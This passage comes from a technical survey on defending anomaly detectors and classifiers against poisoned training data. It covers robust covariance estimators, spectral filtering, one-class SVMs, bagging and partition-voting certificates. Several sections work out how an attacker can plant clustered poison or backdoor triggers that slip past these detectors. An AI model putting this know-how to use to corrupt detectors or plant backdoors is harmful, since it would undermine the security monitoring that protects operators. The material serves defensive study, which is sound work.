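The concentration step never raises the determinant. *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024) traces the original proof to a uniqueness property that Grübel established in 1988, but a short direct argument also proves it. Let μ₁ and Σ₁ be the mean and covariance of the old subset, and μ₂ and Σ₂ those of the new one, using h as the divisor in both covariances.

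- The squared distances of the old subset's records, measured with μ₁ and Σ₁, average exactly p.
- The new subset contains the h smallest distances, so its average is at most p.
- Measuring from μ₂ instead of μ₁ can only lower that average, because a mean minimises the sum of squared distances to its own records.
- The average is now the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ₁⁻¹Σ₂. Those p eigenvalues are therefore at most 1 on average.
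- The product of nonnegative numbers whose average is at most 1 is also at most 1. The product here is det Σ₂/det Σ₁, so the determinant has not risen.

Since there are finitely many subsets, the steps must end. They may end at a subset that is more compact than its neighbours but not the most compact overall, so the algorithm needs many starts. Hubert and colleagues also describe DetMCD, which replaces the random draws with six fixed starting estimates. It runs faster, gives the same answer every time, and is less sensitive to poison concentrated at one point.

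### Intrusion detectors with trimmed covariance

Shyu, Chen and colleagues used a simpler robust covariance estimate in an early intrusion detector, described in *A Novel Anomaly Detection Scheme Based on Principal Component Classifier* (2003). They assumed that some intrusions might be hidden in the training data, so they computed ordinary Mahalanobis distances, deleted the 0.5% of records with the largest distances, and estimated the correlation matrix from the rest.

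Their detector then computes principal components from that matrix and adds up a record's squared scores, each divided by the variance of its component. The sum over all components equals the squared Mahalanobis distance. Shyu and colleagues split it into two parts with separate thresholds. The first part covers the major components that together explain about half the variation and catches extreme values. The second covers the minor components with variances below 0.20 and catches records that break the usual correlations. They didn't trust the chi-square cutoff on network data, so they took both thresholds from the training scores. For a total false alarm rate of 2%, each threshold is the 98.99% quantile.

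On connection records from the KDD Cup 1999 data set, the detector caught 98.94% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.92%, and 97.89% of its alarms were genuine. It did better than nearest-neighbour detectors and the local outlier factor. The three percentages imply that about 30% of the test records were attacks. If attacks were 1% of traffic and the error rates stayed the same, only about half the alarms would be genuine.

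These results are for the whole classifier and don't isolate the benefit of trimming. Trimming offers little protection against a deliberate attacker because it relies on ordinary distances, which poison can mask. In the two-dimensional example, the 0.5% of records with the largest distances are all clean, so trimming would delete none of the poison and slightly raise its share. More features make this worse, because with 40 features, squared distances in any training set average about 40, but identical records that make up 2.5% of the data can't have a squared distance above 39. Trimming is better suited to a few scattered intrusions, which is the case Shyu and colleagues had in mind.

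*A novel unsupervised anomaly detection based on robust principal component classifier* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2006) also describes an intrusion detector built on robust principal components. It combines distances in component space with the reconstruction error.

### Too many features

The MCD needs enough records per feature. If h ≤ p, every subset of h records lies in a hyperplane and its covariance matrix has a determinant of zero, so n must be above 2p. Hubert and colleagues recommend n > 5p to reduce noise, although their own wine example, with 59 records and 13 features, falls slightly short of that.

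Random starts also become unreliable. With 20% poison and 54 features, a random draw of 55 records is entirely clean about once in 214,000 attempts. FAST-MCD can still succeed from a slightly poisoned start, but there is little assurance that it will. The minimum regularized covariance determinant (MRCD) avoids both problems. It mixes the covariance of each subset with a fixed, well-conditioned matrix, so the determinant can't be zero, and it uses fixed starts like DetMCD. Hubert and colleagues report that it performs well in simulations with 1,000 features. MRCD still assumes that clean data form a single elliptical cloud, which *Outlier detection in non-elliptical data by kernel MRCD* (2020) aims to relax.

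An operator could avoid covariance matrices and take the median of each feature separately. This is fast, but small errors add up across features. If the clean data is normally distributed with variance 1, and 10% of the training set is poison with very high values, the median of a feature moves by 0.14. If the attacker does this to all p features, the centre moves by 0.14 × √p, which is 1.0 for 54 features and 4.4 for 1,000.

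The poisoned records don't have to look unusual. The attack works with a value of 0.2 in each of 1,000 features, which puts a record 6.3 from the true centre, while a typical clean record lies about 32 away. This attack would move the ordinary mean by only 0.6, less than it moves the coordinate-wise median, which was meant to improve on the mean.

### Spectral filtering

In 2016, Diakonikolas and colleagues showed how to estimate a mean in many dimensions efficiently without an error that grows with the number of features. Their method, now usually called spectral filtering, looks for the trace that poison leaves in the covariance matrix. In its simplest form, the clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, and the steps are:

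1. Give every record a weight of 1.
2. Compute the weighted mean and covariance, and find the direction with the largest variance.
3. If that variance is small enough for clean data, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, score each record by its squared distance from the mean along that direction. Multiply its weight by one minus its score divided by the largest score, and return to step 2.

In the two-dimensional example, the variance is largest along the first axis, at 16.8. The poison scores 8² = 64, and clean records score 5 on average. The poison's weight drops to zero, while clean records lose about 8% of theirs. The centre moves from (2, 0) to (0.07, 0), the variance no longer exceeds 1 in any direction, and the filter stops. Masking doesn't occur because the filter compares the variance with a known clean value, whereas the Mahalanobis detector divides by the poisoned variance.

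The stopping rule works because poison can't move the mean far without adding variance. If a share ε of the data moves the mean by δ, it adds at least (1 − ε)δ²/ε to the variance in the direction of the move. With 10% poison, moving the mean by 1 adds at least 9 to the variance. The formula doesn't depend on the number of features, so if the largest variance in any direction is small, the error in the mean is guaranteed to be small however many features there are.

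However, the filter can't require a variance of exactly 1. The weighting in step 4 reliably removes more poison than clean data only while the poison accounts for most of the total score. With 10% poison, this is true until the variance falls to about 2, which leaves an error of up to 0.35. If the clean data are normal, a filter can reduce the error further by checking whether more records lie far from the center than a normal distribution predicts. With few records per feature, chance alone also raises the largest variance, so the threshold has to be higher.

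The main obstacle for a traffic detector is that the operator doesn't know the clean covariance. The directions of largest variance in backbone traffic include the ordinary daily cycle, so a filter designed for equal variances would start by removing the busiest and quietest hours. Diakonikolas and colleagues extended the method to normally distributed data with unknown covariance by filtering on products of pairs of features, but the number of records needed grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

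### Corrupted cells and deep representations

The MCD and spectral filtering both accept or discount whole records, so they can fail completely when the bad values are scattered across many records. If each feature has 1% of its values corrupted, independently of the other features, then 42% of records contain at least one corrupt value when there are 54 features, and half do when there are 69.

*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) develops versions of the MCD for both situations. The casewise version keeps or drops whole records. The cellwise version, which builds on work by Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, predicts each value from the other retained values in its record and flags it if the prediction is too far off. It then estimates the mean and covariance from the unflagged values. A penalty for each flag and a minimum of h retained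 values per feature keep it from discarding too much. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for n records, the estimates stay bounded as long as at most n − h values of any one feature are corrupt. Chaff in every time slice on a link would exceed that limit.

They apply both versions to deep representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or an image. The detector learns the centre and covariance of normal examples, such as human-written text, and measures the Mahalanobis distance from each new example to that centre. If the normal examples fall into several classes, it uses the distance to the nearest class.

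The results are mixed. On text from GPT-5.4, the casewise version reached an AUC of 0.969, similar to the best competing detector. It separated human text from the unwatermarked output of a small language model with 78% accuracy, against 72% for the cellwise version. On adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to mislead a classifier, the robust detectors did well in easy cases. In harder cases with 100 image classes, they did worse than a Mahalanobis detector with an ordinary covariance matrix. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the robust detectors' covariance estimates are unstable with so many classes and dimensions.

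Their strongest claim for the cellwise version is about detecting hallucinations, false statements in generated text. It reached an AUC of 0.751 without reference texts, against 0.644 for the better of two language-model baselines, which need them. The baselines and the cellwise version also seem to have run on different data sets, since the reported error rates imply that 62% of the baselines' test items were hallucinated, against about 42% of the cellwise version's. With reference texts, the cellwise version's AUC was 0.557, below both baselines.

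The dimension reduction that Zhang and colleagues use also weakens the case for working cell by cell. Before estimating anything, they project each representation onto a smaller number of random directions. Each projected value mixes all the original values, so one corrupt original value affects the whole projected record.

None of their experiments poisons the normal examples. The robustness of these detectors to an attacker therefore rests on the breakdown theorems alone.

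## The outlier-fraction setting in one-class support vector machines

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) can fit a boundary of almost any shape around the clean data, whereas a Mahalanobis detector is limited to an ellipsoid, even with a robust covariance matrix. Before training, the designer sets ν (nu), the largest share of training points that may fall outside the boundary. An operator who suspects contamination can raise ν to let more poisoned points fall outside. This limits each poisoned point's influence but doesn't remove it, unlike the MCD, which gives excluded records no weight.

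### A plane and a sphere

Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, separate the training points from the origin with a plane. A feature map φ first turns each point xᵢ into a vector φ(xᵢ), usually with many more dimensions, so that a flat plane there can correspond to a curved boundary in the original data. The program never computes φ. It needs only the kernel k(x, y), the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y), which measures how similar two points are. For n training points, the one-class SVM minimises

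½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σξᵢ − ρ, subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The detector raises an alarm when the score ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ is below ρ. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which a training point's score falls below ρ, and the objective adds 1/(νn) for each unit of slack.

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, enclose the points in a small sphere instead. With centre a and radius R, support vector data description (SVDD) minimises

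R² + C Σξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Setting the price C to 1/(νn) makes the two methods comparable. Each problem then has an equivalent form, its dual, in which the unknowns are one weight αᵢ per training point. The weights add up to 1, and each lies between 0 and 1/(νn). Both w and a equal the weighted average Σαᵢφ(xᵢ). The one-class SVM chooses the weights that minimise

ΣΣ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

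while SVDD minimises the same sum minus Σαᵢk(xᵢ, xᵢ). If k(x, x) is the same for every point, the extra term is a constant, and the two methods produce the same weights and the same boundary. This is true of the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), for which k(x, x) is always 1. With the linear kernel, which leaves the data as they are, the two methods generally differ.

### Deriving the ν-property

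A training point strictly inside the boundary has weight 0. A point outside has the maximum weight, 1/(νn), which is the penalty per unit of slack in the objective. A point exactly on the boundary can have any weight in between. The points with positive weight are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary.

If m of the n training points lie outside the boundary, together they carry a weight of m/(νn), which can't exceed 1, so m is at most νn. If there are s support vectors, together they carry at most s/(νn), which must reach 1, so s is at least νn. Therefore ν is an upper bound on the share of training points outside the boundary and a lower bound on the share of support vectors. Schölkopf and colleagues also proved that, for smoothly distributed data and suitable kernels, both shares approach ν as the training set grows.

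With 1,000 training points and ν = 0.05, at most 50 points can lie outside the boundary. If 51 of the points are poison, the boundary must enclose at least one of them.

### How much weight poison can carry

With the same 1,000 points and ν = 0.05, no point can have a weight above 1/50. Ten poison points therefore have at most 20% of the total weight, and 50 could have all of it. In general, the poison's share of the weight is at most ε/ν, where ε is the contamination fraction.

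A poison point excluded by the boundary still has the full weight of 0.02, while most of the clean points inside have none. In an ordinary mean of 1,000 points, each point would have a weight of 0.001, so the excluded point has 20 times the weight it would have in the mean.

In a linear data description, that weight lets a single point move the centre without limit. Suppose 999 clean readings are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the attacker adds one reading far above them.

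| Poison reading | Centre | Readings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −9.5 to 9.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | −9.4 to 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.7 | −9.0 to 30.4 |
| 10,000 | 190.7 | −9.0 to 390.4 |

Poison at 100 has little effect because clean points at the low end take on more weight and balance it. Once the poison reaches about 490, all the remaining weight is at the low end, and after that the centre moves 2 units for every 100 units the poison moves. The cap limits a point's weight, but the point's pull is its weight multiplied by its distance, so the pull still grows with distance. Huber's function avoids this by reducing the weight as the distance grows. The linear centre has a breakdown point of 1/n, the same as the mean's.

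If ν is 1/n or less, the cap is 1 or more and has no effect. *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (2026) describes a similar weakness in two-class machines without slack, where a single outlier may change the classifier completely.

### A bounded kernel and islands of poison

The Gaussian kernel limits how far poisoned points can move the centre. Every mapped point φ(x) has length 1, and no two are more than √2 apart, so no amount of poison can move their weighted average further than that. A poisoned point at 10,000 does no more harm than one at 1,000, because its similarity to the clean data is practically zero in both cases.

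The attacker can still create a separate accepted region, an island around the poison. Suppose several identical poison points lie far from the clean data and carry a share t of the weight. Let q be the squared length of the clean points' own weighted average, which is small when the clean data are varied and close to 1 when they are nearly identical. The one-class SVM then minimises

(1 − t)²q + t²,

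which is smallest at t = q/(1 + q). If q is 0.25, the best share for the poison is 0.2. With ν = 0.05 and 1,000 training points, ten poison points can carry that much. They then lie on the boundary, so a later attack at the same spot raises no alarm. With five poison points, the cap holds their share at 0.1 and they stay outside.

The best share never exceeds one half, because q is at most 1. The detector therefore always accepts a tight, remote cluster of poison once ε reaches half of ν, so setting ν slightly above the expected contamination is not enough. In the example with q = 0.25, ν would have to be about five times ε.

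### The price of a high ν

Raising ν lowers the cap, but it also pushes more clean data outside the boundary. The next table is for 1,000 training points.

| ν | Cap on each weight | Most that 10 poison points can carry | Most that 50 poison points can carry | Limit on clean points outside if there is no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 20% | 100% | 50 |
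| 0.10 | 0.01 | 10% | 50% | 100 |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 4% | 20% | 250 |

The number of clean points outside the boundary is usually close to the limit in the last column. If an operator chose ν = 0.25 to withstand 5% poison and the training data turned out to be clean, the detector would reject about a quarter of normal traffic. That is about 500 false alarms in a week of 2,016 five-minute windows.

The operator could train with a high ν, which keeps the cap on each training point's weight low, and then lower the threshold ρ until the false alarm rate is acceptable. But lowering ρ also enlarges the accepted region, possibly enough to include the poisoned points, and the operator needs trustworthy data to choose ρ.

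An operator can't tell from the training data alone which ν is right. Tax and Duin (2001) explain that a one-class method, unlike an ordinary classifier, has examples on only one side of its boundary, so it is hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit. Labelled attacks would help, and SVDD can use them to tighten its sphere, but most operators have few. Choosing ν to withstand poison also requires an estimate of the contamination fraction, which the operator usually doesn't know. If ν is too low when there are many outliers, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) mentions long training times and models that are too sensitive to noise.

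The same work tracks the ratio of outliers to inliers over time and treats a change in it as a sign that the data have changed. Poison outside the current boundary would also raise this ratio. But if the operator responds by retraining on the new data, the ν-property guarantees that the ratio on the training set is again at most ν/(1 − ν), or 0.053 for ν = 0.05, so the warning disappears whether or not the new boundary includes the poison.

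### Poisoned intrusion detectors

Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022), in *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, tested Gaussian-kernel one-class SVMs that monitor system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. They described each recorded trace by how often each call occurs. One data set was ADFA-LD, a public collection with 833 normal traces from a Linux server and six kinds of attack, three of which they used. The other came from two database applications, CouchDB and MongoDB.

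They trained on 90% of the normal traces and tested on the rest plus an equal number of attack traces, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The attacker knew the model and inserted real attack traces into the training set, in amounts from 5% to 20% of the clean traces. That is a contamination fraction of 4.8% to 16.7%. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the traces:

- **Nearest first** takes the attack traces closest to the current boundary. It did harm only above a certain amount of poison, which varied by application.
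- **Furthest first** takes those furthest outside the boundary. It did the most damage, in some cases cutting accuracy to 0.5 with less than 10% poison.
- **ALFA**, adapted from an attack on two-class SVMs, searches for a combination that does the most damage jointly. Its effect fluctuated, and it did less well than the simpler furthest-first rule.

The furthest traces may have succeeded despite the bounded kernel because they formed a separate region. Zhang and colleagues don't report their value of ν, so their results can't be compared with the cap on the poison's weight.

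ADFA-LD has only 91 traces of the attack that adds a user account, but a balanced test set needs about 83 and 10% poison needs another 75. The training and test sets therefore seem to have shared attack traces. Detecting traces that were also in the training data is harder than detecting new examples of the same attack. The CouchDB data had enough attack traces to keep the two sets separate.

Zhang and colleagues cleaned the training data with DBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm. It keeps points that have at least 100 neighbours within a distance of 0.3, along with the neighbours of such points, and labels the rest as outliers. If it finds a single cluster, the defender deletes the outliers and trains on what remains. If it finds several, an expert has to examine them. After cleaning, accuracy on the add-user attack was 0.84, compared with 0.85 without poison, and it stayed there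 as the amount of poison grew. Fewer than 100 poison traces far from the normal ones can't form a cluster, so DBSCAN removes them all. An attacker who knew about the cleaning step could choose traces close enough to normal clusters to survive it, but the experiments didn't include such an attacker. Zhang and colleagues didn't try to make the one-class SVM itself more robust, leaving that for future work.

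Ozbek and colleagues found the one-class SVM relatively stable on their water-treatment data. As with their PCA detector, this is weak evidence of safety against a determined attacker, because they did not choose the poisoned data to target a particular detector. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, let the attacker use the detector's boundary to choose the poisoned data.

### Estimating the attacker's effort

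*Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (Bhargava, 2019), a Purdue University thesis, estimates the expected minimum number of poison points needed to attack one-class SVMs and two density-based detectors. An operator needs this number to judge whether a detector is robust enough. The thesis assumes that the attacker can't alter the attack itself. For example, a thief with a stolen credit card wants to make one large purchase, and splitting it into ordinary amounts would defeat the purpose. The thief therefore adds benign-looking transactions until the detector accepts the large one.

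Bhargava and Clifton, in *Poisoning Attacks Against SVM based Anomaly Detection Techniques*, assume that this attacker knows the training algorithm and some or all of the information about the training set, such as its distribution. The poisoned points shift the boundary towards the planned attack. Bhargava checked the estimates against the number of points needed to hide actual anomalies in standard test data, including network intrusions, card fraud and thyroid disease.

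The island calculation gives a rough estimate of the same kind. For a remote attack and a Gaussian kernel, the attacker needs about

νn × q/(1 + q)

points. This is 10 for the 1,000-point example, and would be 100 with 10,000 training points or 40 with ν = 0.2, if q stayed at 0.25. A larger training set thus raises the number of points the attacker must plant, though not the fraction. An attack nearer to the clean data needs less poison, because the clean points already contribute to the score there.

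Bhargava also developed methods for detecting ongoing poisoning from the drift it causes in the data, and one of these methods uses an ensemble. The methods worked, but they made the anomaly detector less accurate.

### Variants for contaminated data

Removing the worst points would eliminate their capped weight, but choosing them optimally is NP-complete even for the simplest one-class SVM without slack. No known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time, so practical methods change the penalty or use an approximate rule to exclude points.

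The least-squares one-class SVM is easier to train but more fragile, because it penalises squared errors and so gives each point a weight proportional to its error, with no cap. *One Class Restricted Kernel Machines* (2025) identifies poor performance on contaminated data as a main drawback of this method and many of its variants. One remedy is a penalty with an adjustable shape, which can reproduce the absolute error or the Cauchy loss. With the absolute error, a point's weight stops growing with distance, and with the Cauchy loss it eventually falls, much as in Tukey's function. *One Class Restricted Kernel Machines* instead proposes projecting the points into a latent space, a set of learned features, and drawing the boundary there.

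*RoCA* (2025), a paper on time-series anomalies, groups methods for training on contaminated data into three kinds. Soft-boundary methods let some points fall outside the boundary, as ν does. Refinement methods train once, give zero weight to the points with the largest errors, and train again. Latent outlier exposure uses suspected anomalies as examples of what the detector should reject. *RoCA* adopts a term of this last kind and criticises soft boundaries as too lenient to separate normal from abnormal data. It also says that points outside a soft boundary do not contribute to the model of normality, but in a one-class SVM those points have the largest weights. Latent outlier exposure could be risky if an attacker can get normal records labelled as suspicious, because the detector would then learn to raise alarms at them.

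*Data Depth as a Risk* (Castellanos and Mozharovskyi, 2025) solves a separate problem for each record instead of learning a single boundary, and describes this approach as robust to contaminated training data. To score a new record, it trains an ordinary two-class SVM to separate the record from the whole training set, with half the total weight on the record and half on the training set. The remaining classification loss, between 0 and 1, is the record's depth. Anomalies are easier to separate than records deep inside the data, so they have lower depth.

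Clustered poison gains much less weight here. Suppose 10% of the training data is a remote cluster and the new record is an attack inside it. The SVM can put the whole cluster on the attack's side and the clean data on the other. With scores of −1 and +1 for the two sides, each misclassified poison point has a loss of 2, so the depth is ½ × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. A threshold above 0.1 would catch the attack, and there is no ν to magnify the poison's share. The SVM has to be flexible enough to separate the cluster, but not so flexible that it can separate a typical normal record from the rest, because then every depth would fall towards zero. Scoring is also slow because the detector has to train a new SVM for each record, and the time for each one grows roughly with the square of the number of training points.

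## Bagging, random subspaces and voting over split training data

Robust estimators change how a single detector computes its model, while an ensemble combines many ordinary models. How well an ensemble withstands poisoned data depends on how many of its models train on each poisoned record and how the operator combines their outputs.

### Bagging and the share of poison

Breiman introduced bagging in 1996. From a training set of n records, a program draws n records at random with replacement, so some records appear several times in the resample and others not at all. It trains a model on the resample and repeats both steps, often 50 or 100 times. It then averages the models' outputs or takes a majority vote.

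Bagging leaves the average proportion of poison unchanged. If 1% of the training set is poison, the average resample is also 1% poison. When n records are drawn with replacement from a training set of size n, each draw misses a given poisoned record with probability 1 − 1/n, so the whole resample omits it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% for any large n. Other resamples contain the record two or three times, which offsets the ones that omit it.

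Few resamples exclude every poisoned record when there are several. If the attacker controls five of 1,000 records, the chance that a resample contains none of them is 0.995 to the power 1,000, or about 0.7%, so an ensemble of 100 models would probably include at most one trained without poisoned records. About 44% of resamples contain fewer than five copies of poisoned records, 18% contain exactly five and 38% contain more.

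The effect on an estimate depends on the learner. The next table uses the earlier example of a single network link with eleven readings, two of which the attacker replaced. The bagged results are for a very large number of resamples.

| Estimate of the centre | Two planted readings of 200 | Two planted readings of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 119.1 | 3,719 |
| Average of bagged means | 119.1 | 3,719 |
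| Median | 102 | 102 |
| Average of bagged medians | 102.7 | 245 |
| Median of bagged medians | 102 | 102 |

Bagging leaves the mean unchanged but makes the median less robust. In about 0.7% of resamples, copies of the planted readings fill at least six of the eleven places, so their median is the planted value. Even one planted reading can fill six places by chance, so replacing a single reading can make the averaged median grow without limit. Its breakdown point is therefore 1/n, the same as the mean's. An operator who bags a robust estimator should combine the results with a median.

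Averaging does help with learners that react strongly to a single record. Suppose the detector's threshold is the largest training reading, and the attacker replaces the 94 with a 200. A single detector then has a threshold of 200. Only 65% of resamples contain the planted reading, so the average of the bagged thresholds is about 167, and an attack at 180 sets off an alarm. Grandvalet described this effect in 2004 as equalising influence, because bagging reduces the influence of the few records that dominate a model. But the protection is small, because the attacker could hide the attack at 180 by planting a reading of 221 instead. A majority vote would do worse than averaging here, since 65% of the models would accept the attack.

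### Weighted bagging

Weighted bagging draws isolated records less often. A program first estimates how densely the data lie around each record xᵢ, for example with a kernel density estimate, and then draws the record with a probability proportional to

Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2h²)),

where the sum runs over all training records and h sets how near a neighbour must be to count. A record with no near neighbours gets a weight of 1, from itself alone.

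Suppose ten of 1,000 records are poison, the clean records are normally distributed with independent features of variance 1, and h follows Scott's rule, a common default. The table gives the expected share of poison in a resample.

| | One feature | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bagging | 1% | 1% |
| Weighted, poison scattered far from everything | 0.006% | 0.26% |
| Weighted, poison at one remote point | 0.06% | 2.5% |
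| Weighted, poison at the centre of the clean data | 1.4% | 5.4% |

Weighting records by density almost eliminates remote poison when the data has one feature. With five features, even clean records have few near neighbours, so ten identical poisoned records have a higher local density than a typical clean record, and weighting increases their share. Poison at the centre gains weight in both cases. A central record does little to widen the boundary of a detector trained without labels, but an attacker can mislabel it in a system that learns from labels. Weighting also makes rare, legitimate records scarcer in the resamples, so the detector is more likely to flag such records later.

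Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging Classifiers for Fighting Poisoning Attacks in Adversarial Classification Tasks*, argued that poisoned records are outliers and that bagging should therefore reduce their influence, especially if it draws the most outlying records less often. They tested bagging on a widely used spam filter and on an intrusion detector for web applications, and described the preliminary results as very promising. The argument depends on poisoned records being outliers. An attacker who knows about the weighting can send many similar records, or records that resemble ordinary ones, and the calculation above suggests that the weighting would then favour the poisoned records.

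### Random subspaces

The random subspace method trains each model on all the records but only a random selection of the features. Poison confined to a few features reaches only the models that use them. In the backbone detector with 54 links, chaff along one flow might affect five links. If each model uses ten links chosen at random, 34% of the models use none of the five, but the share falls to 2.6% if each model uses 27 links.

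Those clean models don't help against chaff, though, because the later attack travels along the same five links, which their inputs exclude. Any model whose inputs include the attack traffic was also trained on a poisoned link. Random subspaces would be more useful if the attack also showed up in features that the attacker could not poison, such as the readings of a separate sensor.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, investigated whether bagging and random subspaces make the weights of several linear spam filters more even, and the filters therefore harder to evade. A linear filter scores a message by adding up a weight for each of its features, such as a suspicious word. A spammer who misspells one word removes half of the score if that word carries half of the total weight, but only a tenth if ten words carry equal weights.

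The spammer in these experiments changed messages sent to a filter that had already been trained, which is a different threat from poisoning. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014), the same three researchers call such attacks exploratory and attacks on the learning process causative. Evenly spread weights make a message harder to disguise, but they give no reason to expect that a filter trained on poisoned mail learned the right weights. The 2014 paper also warns that cross-validation, the usual way to compare classifiers, assumes that future data will resemble the data at hand. An operator who chooses between ensembles by cross-validating on poisoned records is partly favoring the one that fits the poison best.

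### A guarantee from disjoint parts

In ordinary bagging, a single planted record reaches about 63% of the models. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, let it reach only one. Their method has three steps:

1. Apply a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a record into a number, to assign each training record to one of k parts.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give a new input to all k models and return the class with the most votes.

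An inserted or deleted record changes the contents of one part, so it can change at most one model's vote. In the worst case, that model switches from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two votes. Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10. After 14 insertions the vote is at worst 26 to 24, and the leading class still wins. A fifteenth could make it 25 to 25, and then the outcome depends on the rule for ties. If n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the leading class and the runner-up, the prediction survives

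⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

insertions or deletions when ties go to the leading class, and ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − 1)/2⌋ when they don't. Altering an existing record is equivalent to deleting one record and inserting another, possibly in a different part, so it counts as two changes. A 40 to 10 vote therefore survives seven alterations.

The proof makes no assumption about what the planted records contain or how the models learn. It holds even if an attacker knows the hash function and aims each record at a different model. It does require that each record be assigned to a part based only on its own contents. If the program assigned records to parts in order of arrival, one insertion near the beginning would move every later record to another part and could change every model. Training must also produce the same model from the same records, so Levine and Feizi sort each part and fix the random seed.

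An operator can use the bound without seeing the clean training set, because it applies between any two training sets that differ by few enough records. If the models trained on the possibly poisoned data vote 40 to 10, and the attacker inserted no more than 14 records, models trained on the clean data would have returned the same class.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee extends to backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also adds a trigger pattern to the input, provided that the trigger wouldn't work without the poison. The vote on the triggered input has its own margin, and the attacker has to plant enough records to overcome it.

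### What small parts cost

More models allow a larger guarantee, since about k/2 changes to the training data can overturn even a unanimous vote of k models. But each model then learns from fewer records. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three sets of labelled images: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which the ensemble is still guaranteed to classify half of the test images correctly.

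| Data | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
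| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Ordinary networks trained on all the data exceed 99% accuracy on the digits and 90% on the photographs. The ensemble's accuracy on the digits is therefore a few percentage points lower, but it is protected against 509 insertions, or 0.8% contamination. On the photographs, accuracy is more than 20 points lower, and the guarantee covers only nine insertions in a set of 50,000, or 0.02%. Adding models to the photograph ensemble reduces both its accuracy and the number of insertions covered, because less accurate models agree less and the margins shrink faster than the number of models grows.

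The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the images without their labels, and needs the labels in its own part of the data only for the final step. With 1,000 models, this version classified 89.0% of the photographs correctly, and its median guarantee covered 392 changed labels. It won't help most anomaly detectors, because they train on unlabelled records and the attacker poisons the records themselves.

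*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) offers a general explanation for the difference between digits and photographs. The conjecture is that if the best possible learner needs at least n clean records to classify an input correctly, a training set of N records can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Training data for a simple task can therefore be split into more parts that are each large enough to learn from. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence. There would still be room for improvement, because the constant factor can be large in practice and no one can be sure that an actual learner is the most data-efficient.

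### Certified bagging and later refinements

Bagging can provide a guarantee too, if the resamples are small. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, draw k records with replacement from n. If the attacker altered r records, the share of resamples containing at least one of them is

1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ.

For the 60,000 digits with k = 100 and r = 100, 15.4% of the models train on poisoned data. In the worst case, all of them switch from the leading class to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 30.7 percentage points. A class that leads by 66% to 34% would still win. Jia and colleagues prove that no larger guarantee is possible without assumptions about the learner.

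These shares refer to all possible resamples, which are far too many to train on. Jia and colleagues train 1,000 models and calculate how far the true shares might be from the observed ones. Because they want 99.9% confidence about all 10,000 test images at once, they can conclude only that at least 98.2% of all resamples would give the same vote, even when all 1,000 models agree. With k = 100, the ensemble classified 91.1% of the digits correctly with a guarantee against 100 altered training images.

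Larger resamples make the models more accurate on clean data, but the guarantee then shrinks faster as the amount of poison grows. At the usual size, k = n, the formula for insertions gives a guarantee of zero, even if the vote is unanimous. To improve accuracy, the advice in statistics, which Levine and Feizi trace to Bühlmann, is to train each model on half of the records, but every poisoned record then reaches half of the models. The certified results therefore do not support bagging as most people practise it.

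Training models on disjoint parts of the data offers similar protection to training them on small random resamples when little of the data is poisoned. Levine and Feizi compare the two methods for 60,000 records, 50 labels per model and 200 changed labels. At most 16.7% of the models receive a changed label with disjoint parts, compared with 15.4% with random resamples. Their guarantee for disjoint parts is certain, however, while the one for random resamples has a small chance of being wrong. They also report larger median guarantees than Jia and colleagues, but the two teams count changes differently. Levine and Feizi count each altered image as two changes, so their 448 changes correspond to 224 altered images.

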